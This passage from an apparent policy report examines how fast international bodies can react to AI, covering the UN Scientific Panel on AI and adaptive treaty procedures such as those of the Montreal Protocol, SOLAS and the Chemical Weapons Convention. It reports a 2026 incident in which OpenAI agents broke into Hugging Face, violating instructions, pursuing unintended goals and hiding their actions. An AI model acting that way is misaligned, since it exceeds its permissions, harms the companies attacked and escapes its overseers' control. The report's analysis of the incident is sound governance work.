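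## Can a standing scientific panel keep governments up to date?

A government can take "reasonable steps" against runaway AI agents only if its officials know what current agents can do and which precautions work. Most governments lack the experts to find out for themselves. The Scientific Panel is partly meant to make up for this by giving every member state the same evidence from the same people.

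### What the Assembly asked for

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's 40 members serve for three years "in their personal capacity", not as representatives of a government or an employer. They review existing research and do none of their own. Each year they must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report. They may tell governments how often AI agents break their instructions, for example, but not that governments should license the companies that build the agents. Between reports they can publish *thematic briefs*, assessments of a single subject, whenever they see a need. Military AI is outside their mandate.

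Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, the two left policy recommendations out of the first report to keep the Panel's work from becoming politicised.

Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Guterres recommended the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. The panel's terms allow no more than two members of the same nationality or with the same employer, exclude UN staff and require members to disclose conflicts of interest.

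States had founded the Panel without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on its members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, citing the nominee's close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Two Americans sit on the Panel despite the US vote against it, since members do not represent their governments.

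### Twenty-one months to a first report

World leaders promised the Panel in the Global Digital Compact, a technology policy agreement they adopted in September 2024. The first draft of the Panel's terms dates from 19 March 2025 (Morse, Trager and Lall, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). By 17 July, negotiators had reached their fourth revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025).

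| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2024 | Leaders promise a panel | |
| 19 March 2025 | First draft of the terms | 6 months |
| 26 August 2025 | The Assembly founds the Panel | 5 months |
| 12 February 2026 | The Assembly appoints the members | 5½ months |
| 1 July 2026 | Preliminary report | 4½ months |
| 21 September 2026 | First thematic brief, on the Hugging Face incident | 12 weeks |

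States took nearly 17 months to write the panel's terms and choose its members. The members then wrote their report in four and a half months, although they first met on 3 March and, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, did not meet in person until April, in Madrid. This comparison slightly overstates the experts' speed, because the report was only preliminary and they will publish their first comprehensive one in 2027.

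Most of the 17 months went into setting up the Panel, which the Assembly doesn't have to do again. It will have to appoint new members when the current terms end in February 2029, and the United States could demand another vote then.

A yearly report also ages between editions. Suppose a panel publishes every *T* months and its evidence is *g* months old at publication. The evidence in the latest report will then be *g* + *T*/2 months old on average, and *g* + *T* months old just before the next edition appears. The preliminary report cites data from as late as 28 May, less than five weeks before publication, but much of the research in it is older. If *T* is 12 and *g* is 2, the evidence is eight months old on average and 14 months old at worst. If the length of task that AI agents can finish doubles every four months, it grows fourfold in eight months and elevenfold in 14.

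Governments therefore shouldn't rely on the annual report to learn what the latest models can do, so the thematic briefs have to cover that. The report is more useful for subjects that change slowly, such as which safeguards have a good record or which countries lack computing power.

### The first thematic brief

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, which the company had reported five days earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The Panel published its brief on the incident exactly two months later, at the start of the General Assembly's week of leaders' speeches. That two-month gap is between a quarter and a half of one doubling, based on the doubling times in the Panel's report.

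The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's official summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long thought this would require a system with a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that let it do so. The Panel found all three in the July incident.

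Its members concluded that people had stopped these agents but might not be able to stop more capable ones. They blamed the immediate failure on neglect of basic cyber security, but they were more worried that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals and hide what they are doing. Safeguards that work today may fail once agents can understand and plan around them. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not find their uncertainty about it reassuring.

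METR had published its own investigation in August, which the Panel cited, so a government with good technical staff could have learned much of this a month earlier. For governments without such staff, the brief's advantage was that its authors came from every region of the world and OpenAI had not chosen them.

### Two other ways to run a panel

The best-known scientific panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988. Like the AI Panel, it reviews existing research and gives no policy advice. But governments help decide what it studies, comment on its drafts and approve the summary of each report line by line. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the IPCC's assessment cycle takes six to seven years and that of its biodiversity counterpart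 takes three.

The *International AI Safety Report* is closer to the Panel. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, and Bengio chairs it too. He and his co-authors published an interim version after six months and a full report in January 2025. Because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, they added two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025, before the second edition in February 2026.

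| | Scientific Panel | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 40 experts | Hundreds of scientists | About 100 experts |
| Main report | Every year | Every six or seven years | Every year |
| Between reports | Thematic briefs | Special reports on single subjects | Short updates |
| Governments' role in the text | None | They comment on drafts and approve the summary line by line | Experts whom they nominate comment on drafts |

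The *International AI Safety Report* was quicker to start than the Panel because its sponsors did not have to negotiate its terms and membership among 193 states. About 30 countries supported it, which makes it easier for the others to say they were not consulted. Publishing it every year seems to help readers notice change. When ministers and experts discussed the second edition in India in February 2026, Bengio said the rapid rise of autonomous agents was a notable change from the year before, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

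The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI saves the most time by not asking governments to approve its text. IPCC delegates can spend more than a week on a summary of a few dozen pages, and one government's objection can hold up a sentence for hours. The AI panel's members need only agree broadly among themselves. The panel states in its preliminary report that no member has to endorse every point, so one dissenter cannot block the text the way one delegation can block agreement in an OEWG.

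The tradeoff is that governments have not formally accepted the AI Panel's findings, so a delegate can reject one without having to explain why their own government approved it, as a delegate rejecting an IPCC finding must. Still, government approval gives the IPCC only a limited advantage. In January 2026, the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC after taking part in the approval of its summaries for more than thirty years.

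Lighter review saves time as well. The IPCC's 2021 report on climate science drew more than 78,000 comments on its drafts, and working through them took years but caught many mistakes. Oweke notes that the AI Panel's thematic briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports, and the Panel issued the first brief as an "advance unedited version". An error in such a brief could do lasting damage, because the Panel's opponents would cite it for years. But under the IPCC's procedure, a brief on the AI agents of 2026 would not have reached governments until around 2030.

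States also saved time by leaving the Panel's terms incomplete. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the Panel was run, and rich countries strongly opposed it. According to Oweke, the negotiators could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, with no process for deciding how the Panel should draft, review and approve its reports. Its members had to work that out themselves while writing the first report. This was sensible if the alternative was another year of talks, but it allows critics to say that nobody knows how the Panel reaches its conclusions.

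### The critics of the brief

Two weeks after the first brief appeared, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticized it in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, starting with its choice of case. They argue that by picking an incident with AI agents, the Panel presented an ordinary failure of security and management as a new kind of danger that needs new technical answers.

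They also object to how the Panel describes the incident. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because it gave them a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules poorly. Writing about what the agents wanted or risked, they argue, shifts the blame from the company to its product. They would rely on corporate liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause and does not depend on disputed theories about AI catastrophe. The Panel did discuss liability, but questioned how courts would establish causation and reasonable care.

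Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had made a similar complaint about the preliminary report in July. He did find one sentence sensible, where the Panel traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

The Panel anticipated part of this criticism. It explained in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, and that this behaviour follows from companies' choices. It also named poor cyber security as the immediate lesson. But the critics are right about the emphasis. The official summary calls the agents' own goals the graver concern and describes agents "knowingly" violating instructions, a strong word to use as shorthand.

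Their alternative explanation is less convincing as a replacement. OpenAI surely did not intend its agents to attack another company, so they were misaligned in the ordinary sense. A company can be negligent for letting badly aligned agents run in a poorly secured system. Liability would give it a reason to fix both problems, but its engineers would still need to know how. The brief might even help people who want to sue, since an AI company can no longer easily claim that nobody could have foreseen such behaviour.

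Tucker and colleagues also criticise the "structural opacity" of the Panel itself. Britain's delegate anticipated this problem on the day of the appointments, and asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Publishing them would take the Panel very little time and let outsiders check, for example, whether it had considered other cases before choosing this one.

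Clear procedures matter more because Bengio both co-chairs the Panel and advocates policies. Two days after the brief came out, he called for licensing at the Security Council, which the Panel could not have done in a report. Members are free to hold opinions, but Xinhua identified him as the Panel's co-chair when it covered the meeting, and a diplomat who dislikes licensing could easily come to see the Panel as a campaign for it.

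Some critics want the Panel to recommend policies rather than stay neutral. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* credits the Panel with confronting the concentration of computing power and data, but faults it for recommending no reforms to redistribute them. The Panel's terms do not allow such recommendations. If states changed the terms, every government that might lose from a recommendation would want to approve the text first, which would soon slow the Panel to the IPCC's pace.

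### Company data and donors' money

Under its terms, the Panel cannot demand anything from AI companies. It reviews existing research, so it depends on what companies publish and what outsiders can discover. Outsiders cannot study a model that its developer keeps private, so the Panel is likely to know least about the most capable systems. *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, identifies this as a general flaw in AI governance, which rests on the assumption that regulators can see much more of frontier development than they can.

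After the July incident, for example, OpenAI itself brought in METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to assess what its agents had done. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR's review was to be short and limited to specific questions, and that METR had said plainly it was not a full investigation of the causes. The Panel could weigh this evidence and compare it with other research, but it could not send anyone to inspect OpenAI's records.

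Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries build systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying what they can do. If governments did this and shared the results, the Panel would have much better material. Until then, a company can keep a dangerous discovery out of the Panel's reports by not publishing it.

Four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to Oweke, who doubts that the Panel can be fully insulated from the industry. Excluding them would remove a possible source of bias, but also people who know how companies train their models. Because the other 36 members could counter any bias, the greater danger is probably that the four are not allowed to share some of what they know.

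Funding is the Panel's other weak point. The Assembly gave it support from UN staff "within existing resources", meaning with no new budget, and invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objects that three high-income governments fund a body that warns about the power of a few rich countries.

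Donors have no formal way to change the text, since neither the UN nor any government approves it, and the terms require contributions to be public. Voluntary funding is also normal for such bodies, including the IPCC. The practical danger is that a donor stops paying. A panel that publishes every six years can survive a year of low funding, but one that must respond to an incident within weeks needs staff already in place.

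### Has the Panel changed any decisions?

When the preliminary report came out, Guterres told reporters that the scientific data was now available and that leaders could no longer claim otherwise. For the Panel to matter, however, some government or UN body has to decide something differently because of it. The likeliest candidates from 2026 are weak:

- **The Security Council's meeting on frontier AI** took place two days after the first brief, but French diplomats had been planning it before the brief appeared.
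- **American officials** reacted to the Hugging Face incident before METR had finished its review, let alone the Panel. A congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records.
- **The call by Finland and other countries** for a new international institution came out on the same day as the brief, so its drafters can hardly have been responding to it.
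- **The Second Committee's draft on AI** supported the Panel's work in November, but that was a decision about the Panel and not one based on its findings.

The panel's members presented their preliminary report to governments at the first Global Dialogue in July. Afterwards, its co-chairs found that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

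Five months is a short time to judge a scientific panel, but the IPCC has a longer record. It finished its first report in August 1990. That December, the General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty, and governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. The report was not the only cause, because public concern had been rising since the hot summer of 1988. But it gave governments a common account of the problem when they were ready to act, which probably shortened the agenda delay.

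The IPCC did much less for agreement on who should cut emissions. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of its report on the effects of 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, "welcome" the report, though none of them had blocked the summary. They disagreed with other governments about what to do, and knowing more about the climate did not change their interests as producers of oil and gas.

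A panel can speed up agreement where states disagree about facts, as they do in some disputes about AI. If officials in Washington think that loss of control is a fantasy, evidence from real incidents might change their minds, though they would more readily believe their own experts than a Panel their government voted against. But the American delegate's objection in February was mainly about sovereignty and about technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition", and no thematic brief can answer it. A panel would not have sped up the cyber talks much either, since the experts in 2017 disagreed about the law of armed conflict, not about how malware works.

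The Panel may have more influence on decisions that a government can take alone. In November 2026 it released a brief on how countries can build their own abilities in AI. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice from the UN's innovation network, summarises its findings. Countries do not have to build frontier models to benefit from AI, and a model's safety protections are easier to get around in some less widely used languages. Evaluation sets developed with native speakers let a country measure how well a model works in its own language. A health ministry could start work on such a set next month without asking any other government.

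The next chance at the UN comes in 2027. South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which co-chair the second Dialogue, have to consult governments and look for "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. The Panel's next annual report should be ready for the Dialogue on 3 and 4 May, and the Assembly may decide in September whether to continue the Panel in its present form. Panel members must present each annual report to the Dialogue and may brief the Assembly up to twice a year, but even alarming findings don't oblige governments to reply or UN bodies to reconsider a text.

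## Can mandates and treaties be built to update themselves?

Most treaties are hard to change. Under *Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that wants to amend the main text first needs a third of the parties to support a special conference. There, a majority of all the parties must vote for the amendment, and none may vote against it. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it before it takes effect. The convention's 193 parties have never amended its main text.

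Article XV also has a much easier procedure for changing the convention's lists of chemicals, because chemists keep inventing new ones. A treaty or mandate is *adaptive* if it has a built-in procedure like this for changing its rules or agenda without a full renegotiation. Lawyers have devised several such procedures, and some can bind a state that voted against the change.

### A framework first, the details later

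A *framework treaty* sets out general duties and a procedure for adding *protocols*, which are separate treaties with specific rules. In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer, which required its parties to take "appropriate measures" but set no limits on specific chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments already had a forum and an agreed procedure for adding a protocol, and on 16 September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. It took effect on 1 January 1989. The United Nations (2018) expects the ozone layer to recover by around mid-century.

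A protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so a framework treaty can't make an unwilling government accept the details. States adopted the climate convention in 1992 and its Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. The weapons convention under which states discuss autonomous weapons is also a framework, and its parties have not adopted a protocol since 2003. A framework shortens agenda delay because states have somewhere to take a new problem, but it does much less to shorten agreement delay.

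### Adjusting the numbers

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) goes further by letting the parties make *adjustments*, which change how quickly they must cut the substances already on the protocol's lists. The parties receive a proposal at least six months before they meet. They must try for consensus, but if that fails they can decide by a two-thirds majority, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. It normally takes effect six months after the UN sends out the official notice.

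The double majority protects both groups. Developing countries outnumber the rest by about three to one, so without this rule they could set the timetable for the countries that made most of the chemicals.

The original protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996. They adopted the first change on 29 June 1990, and it took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the US Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Another round also took about eight months, from 7 December 1995 to 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The parties adjusted the protocol at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. They have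 always reached consensus and have never held a vote, although the possibility of losing one gives a reluctant state a reason to compromise.

Article 2(9) also connects evidence to decisions. The parties must review the control measures at least every four years, with the help of expert panels, and they base adjustments on those reviews. By contrast, the Scientific Panel on AI reports to a Dialogue that has no rules to adjust.

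Adjustments can't add a new substance to the lists. That takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In October 2016, the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to add hydrofluorocarbons, which many companies had adopted as a substitute for CFCs and which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The parties had needed only eight months to speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the lists, but this amendment didn't take effect until January 2019, and the United States didn't ratify it until October 2022.

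### Counting silence as consent

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets safety standards for merchant ships. Governments adopted the first version in 1914, after the *Titanic* sank. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only when two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none gathered enough acceptances. Many governments had no objection to the changes but never sent in the paperwork.

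The 1974 version reversed the default. With *tacit acceptance*, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object, as IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* explains. (The IMO, or International Maritime Organization, is the UN agency for shipping.) The steps are in Article VIII, which South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) reproduces in a schedule:

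1. The IMO sends a proposed amendment to all parties at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. The committee, which is open to every party for this purpose, adopts the amendment by two thirds of the votes, with at least a third of the parties present.
3. The parties have two years to object, or a different period of at least one year if two thirds of those voting choose it.
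4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later.

The procedure takes at least two years, or three if the committee does not shorten the objection period. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used a shortened period for a new security code for ships and ports, adopted in December 2002 and in effect from July 2004. Routine changes follow the same steps. For example, a resolution on life-saving equipment, reproduced by the UK government (2020), set 1 July 2015 as the deadline for objections and 1 January 2016 as the effective date.

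A state that objects does not have to apply the amendment. But other governments then no longer have to recognise its ships' safety certificates on that matter, so the ships may have trouble in foreign ports. A state that does not object can still postpone the change for a year.

Tacit acceptance applies only to the technical annex, excluding its first chapter. Changes to that chapter or to the articles still need formal acceptance by two thirds of the parties. Unless an amendment provides otherwise, new rules about a ship's structure apply only to new ships, so an unsafe design can stay at sea for decades. A similar exemption for existing AI models would do less damage, because companies replace their models within a year or two. Open-weight models are the exception, since people can keep running old copies.

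### From Salisbury to the schedule

The Chemical Weapons Convention's easier procedure combines a small committee with a chance for every state to object. A party sends its proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the Council recommends a change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after the official notice. The whole process takes about a year. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the next meeting of all the parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails.

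The parties changed the lists only after attackers in Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. The date of the objection comes from Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*, and the other dates come from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex* (2019).

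| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | The attack in Salisbury | |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of Novichoks | 226 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the change | 90 |
| 10 April 2019 | Russia objects | 86 |
| 27 November 2019 | The meeting of all parties adopts the change | 231 |
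| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies the parties | 13 |
| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect | 180 |

The whole process took 826 days, or about 27 months. The Council used all 90 days it was allowed. Without Russia's objection, the change would have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months earlier. The parties spent most of those eight months waiting for their annual meeting. They could have met sooner in a special session, as they did in June 2018, when they gave the OPCW the power to say who was responsible for a chemical attack.

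In November 2018, Russia submitted its own proposal in five parts, including a group of chemicals that the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020, *Updating the CWC*). The Council did not recommend it, because members disagreed about whether the fifth part met the convention's criteria. Russia then suggested merging it with the Western proposal, but that proposal's three sponsors refused. In September 2019 Russia dropped the fifth part, and the parties adopted both proposals by consensus (OPCW, 2019, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*). The threat of a vote probably helped, since Russia could delay the Western proposal but could not block it alone.

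The longest delay came before any government proposed a change. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the original negotiations, partly to protect their intelligence sources and partly to avoid advertising a new weapon. A former Soviet chemist published the structures about a decade before the attack, and still no government made a proposal. An efficient amendment procedure doesn't help when no one puts the issue on the agenda. Companies and governments may likewise keep a dangerous AI ability secret because describing it would help others copy it.

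The 27 months did limited harm because the convention's general purpose criterion already made it illegal to use Novichoks. Listing them added duties to declare them and accept inspections, but the delay gave a state time to avoid those duties. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, chemists had developed the Novichoks. If Russia finished the demolition before June 2020, it would not have to declare the site. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that the new lists left out one family of Novichoks that the former Soviet chemist had described.

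### How fast is fast enough?

The table compares how long these procedures take with the growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can finish, using the Scientific Panel's doubling times of seven and four months. Each procedure is timed from a formal proposal, except the one in the first row, which is timed from the framework treaty to the protocol's entry into force.

| Procedure | Whom the change binds | Time to take effect | Growth in AI task length |
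|---|---|---|---|
| A first protocol (Vienna to Montreal) | States that ratify it | 45 months | About 90 to 2,600 times |
| Adjustment under the Montreal Protocol | All parties | About 14 months, including notice | 4 to 11 times |
| Tacit acceptance under SOLAS | All parties except objectors | At least 24 months | 11 to 64 times |
| Change to the chemical lists, with no objection | All parties | About 12 months | 3.3 to 8 times |

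All the built-in procedures are far quicker than another round of UN talks, but none would let states update a rule as often as companies release new models. If a treaty named particular AI systems or tests, the list would often be out of date before an amendment took effect.

States could choose shorter periods, including less than six months' notice. Under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, changes to the lists of protected species take effect 90 days after the parties adopt them by a two-thirds vote, except for states that opt out. States could change an AI treaty's annex in three months if the treaty allowed 30 days each for notice, objections and preparation. Governments would have to give officials the power to apply the changes without a new law each time, and companies would need time to comply. A treaty could also let any large incident trigger a meeting, which would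 have removed most of the 231-day wait in the Novichok case.

A harder problem is deciding what can go in the annex. The quick procedures work for quantities and lists, such as the date for phasing out a chemical or the equipment in a lifeboat. They could handle some changes in AI, such as a change in the amount of computing that makes a model worth inspecting. Other changes are more like the arrival of hydrofluorocarbons. If states had agreed on a chatbot treaty in 2023, with an annex of permitted error rates, they could not have used the annex to regulate agents that break into other companies' computers.

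The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best model for dealing with slow updates, because its general ban does not depend on its lists. If an AI treaty similarly paired a duty of care with an annex, slow updates would do less harm, since a government could not excuse a dangerous system by saying it was not yet listed.

A power to update rules also works only if someone is willing to use it. The European Commission's power to change the AI Act's computing threshold works much like tacit acceptance, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to using it.

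### The Global Mechanism's first year

The UN has built one adaptive mandate of its own for cyber security, the Global Mechanism, though it has no power to make binding rules. The chair of the last Open-Ended Working Group says in a UN transcript that the mechanism's design resulted from a three-year process that began with guiding principles in 2023. The General Assembly endorsed it in resolution 80/16, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

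The Mechanism has no end date. It holds a plenary session in each of the first four years of a five-year cycle and a review conference in the fifth. A new chair takes over every two years. EU Cyber Direct explains that the review conference can change how the Mechanism works but does not decide whether it continues. Two dedicated thematic groups prepare its work. One deals with specific security problems and the other with capacity building, and both can hear from technical experts.

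Permanence should shorten agenda delay, because states can bring a new threat to the next session without first founding a new group.

EU Cyber Direct counts AI among the subjects the Mechanism can take up, and slightly overstates the OEWG's limits when it says the group had no mandate to address AI. The OEWG could not discuss AI governance in general, but its mandate, quoted in the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), included "existing and potential threats", and the report warns about AI-generated malware. The group was also free to write new norms but added none, which suggests that a flexible mandate is not enough when states disagree.

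At the Mechanism's first substantive session, from 20 to 24 July 2026, France, Japan, Brazil and others described how AI helps attackers find flaws and enables less skilled people to carry out attacks. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, also records a request not to duplicate other UN talks on AI. Avoiding duplication is a reasonable way to save diplomats' time, but it could leave a gap. The Global Dialogue does not cover military AI, and a Mechanism that avoids AI governance might offer little guidance on how companies should contain their AI agents.

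The break-in at Hugging Face is a fair test of the new calendar. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, while delegates in New York were discussing threats. The thematic groups first meet from 7 to 11 December, and the security group's subject, new threats and technologies that affect critical infrastructure, is broad enough to include runaway agents. But the groups are informal and can't make decisions, so the first regular opportunity for one is the 2027 plenary, about a year after the incident. That is very fast by the standards of the cyber talks, but over that year the length of the tasks agents can finish may have grown three- to eightfold.

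### A flexible agenda with a rigid rule

Any decision the plenary takes will need consensus, the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, said at the organisational session in March, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. The Mechanism can therefore change what it talks about more easily than what states have agreed. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a majority can change the obligations, but the subject is narrow and fixed.

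States soon began arguing about procedure. According to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, the most contested question in March was who would choose the leaders of the thematic groups. López named Australia and Egypt for the security group, and Malaysia and the Netherlands for capacity building. Most delegations welcomed her choice in July, but UNIDIR reports that Nicaragua and Venezuela, among others, wanted all states to appoint the leaders. The method of appointment mattered much more than the individuals because whoever runs a group influences its agenda, and in a permanent body a precedent can last for years.

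The Mechanism has also excluded many of the people who could tell it how technology is changing. States blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part in the first round. A single state can block an applicant without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct counts network operators and security researchers among those excluded. The Strategist's *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda* reports that China firmly defends this veto, arguing that UN forums are political and outsiders can meet elsewhere. States that want to keep the veto also argue that it stops the talks from becoming politicised, and all states agreed to the procedure. But an adaptive body needs to hear about new problems early, which is why the Montreal Protocol's parties set up expert panels. López has since invited experts to join a pool for the thematic groups, which may repair some of the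 damage if states let those experts speak.

Permanence also removes the pressure of a final deadline. The OEWG's members knew that if they failed to agree by 11 July 2025, they would have nothing to show for four years' work. EU Cyber Direct thinks this pressure produced the group's results, and doubts whether a review conference four years away can replace it. But a deadline can also push states to accept a weak text, as it did in Geneva on autonomous weapons. The Mechanism could set its own deadlines, for instance by asking a thematic group for one piece of guidance on AI agents by the 2027 plenary.

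In RUSI's analysis, Lewis reports a widespread fear that the Mechanism will become the cyber version of the UN's committee on outer space, which he calls "famous for its inaction". That committee drafted the Outer Space Treaty in six months in 1966, and its members agreed on four more treaties by 1979 but none since. The committee was permanent and worked by consensus in both periods. The difference was that in the first, the leading powers wanted treaties and there were far fewer members to persuade.

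### Putting such a clause into an AI agreement

The only AI treaty with members from several continents is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the European Union signed in September 2024. It is a framework of general duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its parties meet to discuss how it is working, but an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so the convention lacks an updating procedure like Montreal's.

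Abbott's proposed framework convention on new technologies comes closer to updating itself, because the parties would add detail as they learned more. The September 2026 call by Finland and other countries would instead have states meet when AI crosses a capability threshold. That would suit AI, whose progress does not follow the diplomatic calendar, but the call leaves open what states could decide after they meet.

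States could write a convention on AI incidents that copies the SOLAS rules for amending its annex, but counts shares of the world's AI computing power instead of shares of its merchant fleet. An amendment would then fail if states with half of the computing power objected. In shipping, no country comes near half, since the largest fleets, registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, each have less than a fifth of the tonnage. But the United States has an estimated 75 per cent of AI computing power, so it could block any amendment alone, while China could not.

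Raising the blocking share to 80 per cent would remove the American veto, but it would also give the United States less reason to join. Montreal's double majority has the same problem. If one of the two groups consisted of only two leading AI states, a majority of that group would require both. A rule that protects the leading states as effectively as SOLAS protects the large flag states would therefore give at least one of them a veto.

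Tacit acceptance would still be useful. Governments that oppose a change must object openly before a deadline, so the change isn't held up by those that are merely busy or indifferent. The history of SOLAS before 1974 shows how much delay indifference can cause. States could use a weaker version even for voluntary norms. In April 2022, the OEWG settled its rules on outside participants by a *silence procedure*, in which a text passes if nobody objects by a set time. The Mechanism could update its practical guidance that way between plenaries, although a single objection would still block an update.

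### Would the leading AI states accept one?

A state that accepts an updating clause agrees to rules it has not yet seen. It has to trust future majorities, or the experts who advise them, not to make the treaty intolerable. The existing treaties make that easier by limiting the quick procedures to technical matters and by letting states object, opt out or withdraw. The more such safeguards a treaty has, the more states will join it, but the harder it is to change against a powerful member's wishes.

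Negotiating the clause is usually worth the time. Even if it adds two years to the first agreement, a single revision that takes one year instead of five saves four. But a state that expects to lose the later votes will see faster revision as a disadvantage.

Another objection is democratic, because national parliaments do not vote when the parties to the Montreal Protocol tighten a limit. In 2006, an American appeals court held that a later decision of the parties, on how much of the pesticide methyl bromide countries could keep using, was not law in the United States. This was partly because an international body would otherwise be making American law without Congress. The problem would be more serious for AI, where moving a threshold could decide which companies may release a product.

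The United States, China and Russia all belong to SOLAS, the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so none of them rejects self-updating clauses on principle. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988 by 83 to 0, but by then American companies were looking for substitutes for CFCs and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same limits. American AI companies already lead their market. At the Security Council in September, the US government rejected global structures for controlling AI, while China called for broad consensus and Russia insisted on consensus.

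At present, neither leading power is likely to let a majority set limits on its frontier models. They might accept a clause that covers only incident reporting, on which they already have a narrow deal. A list of reportable incidents goes out of date quickly, and adding to it causes companies some paperwork and embarrassment but does not stop them from selling a model.

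## Is it faster to hand technical detail to expert bodies?

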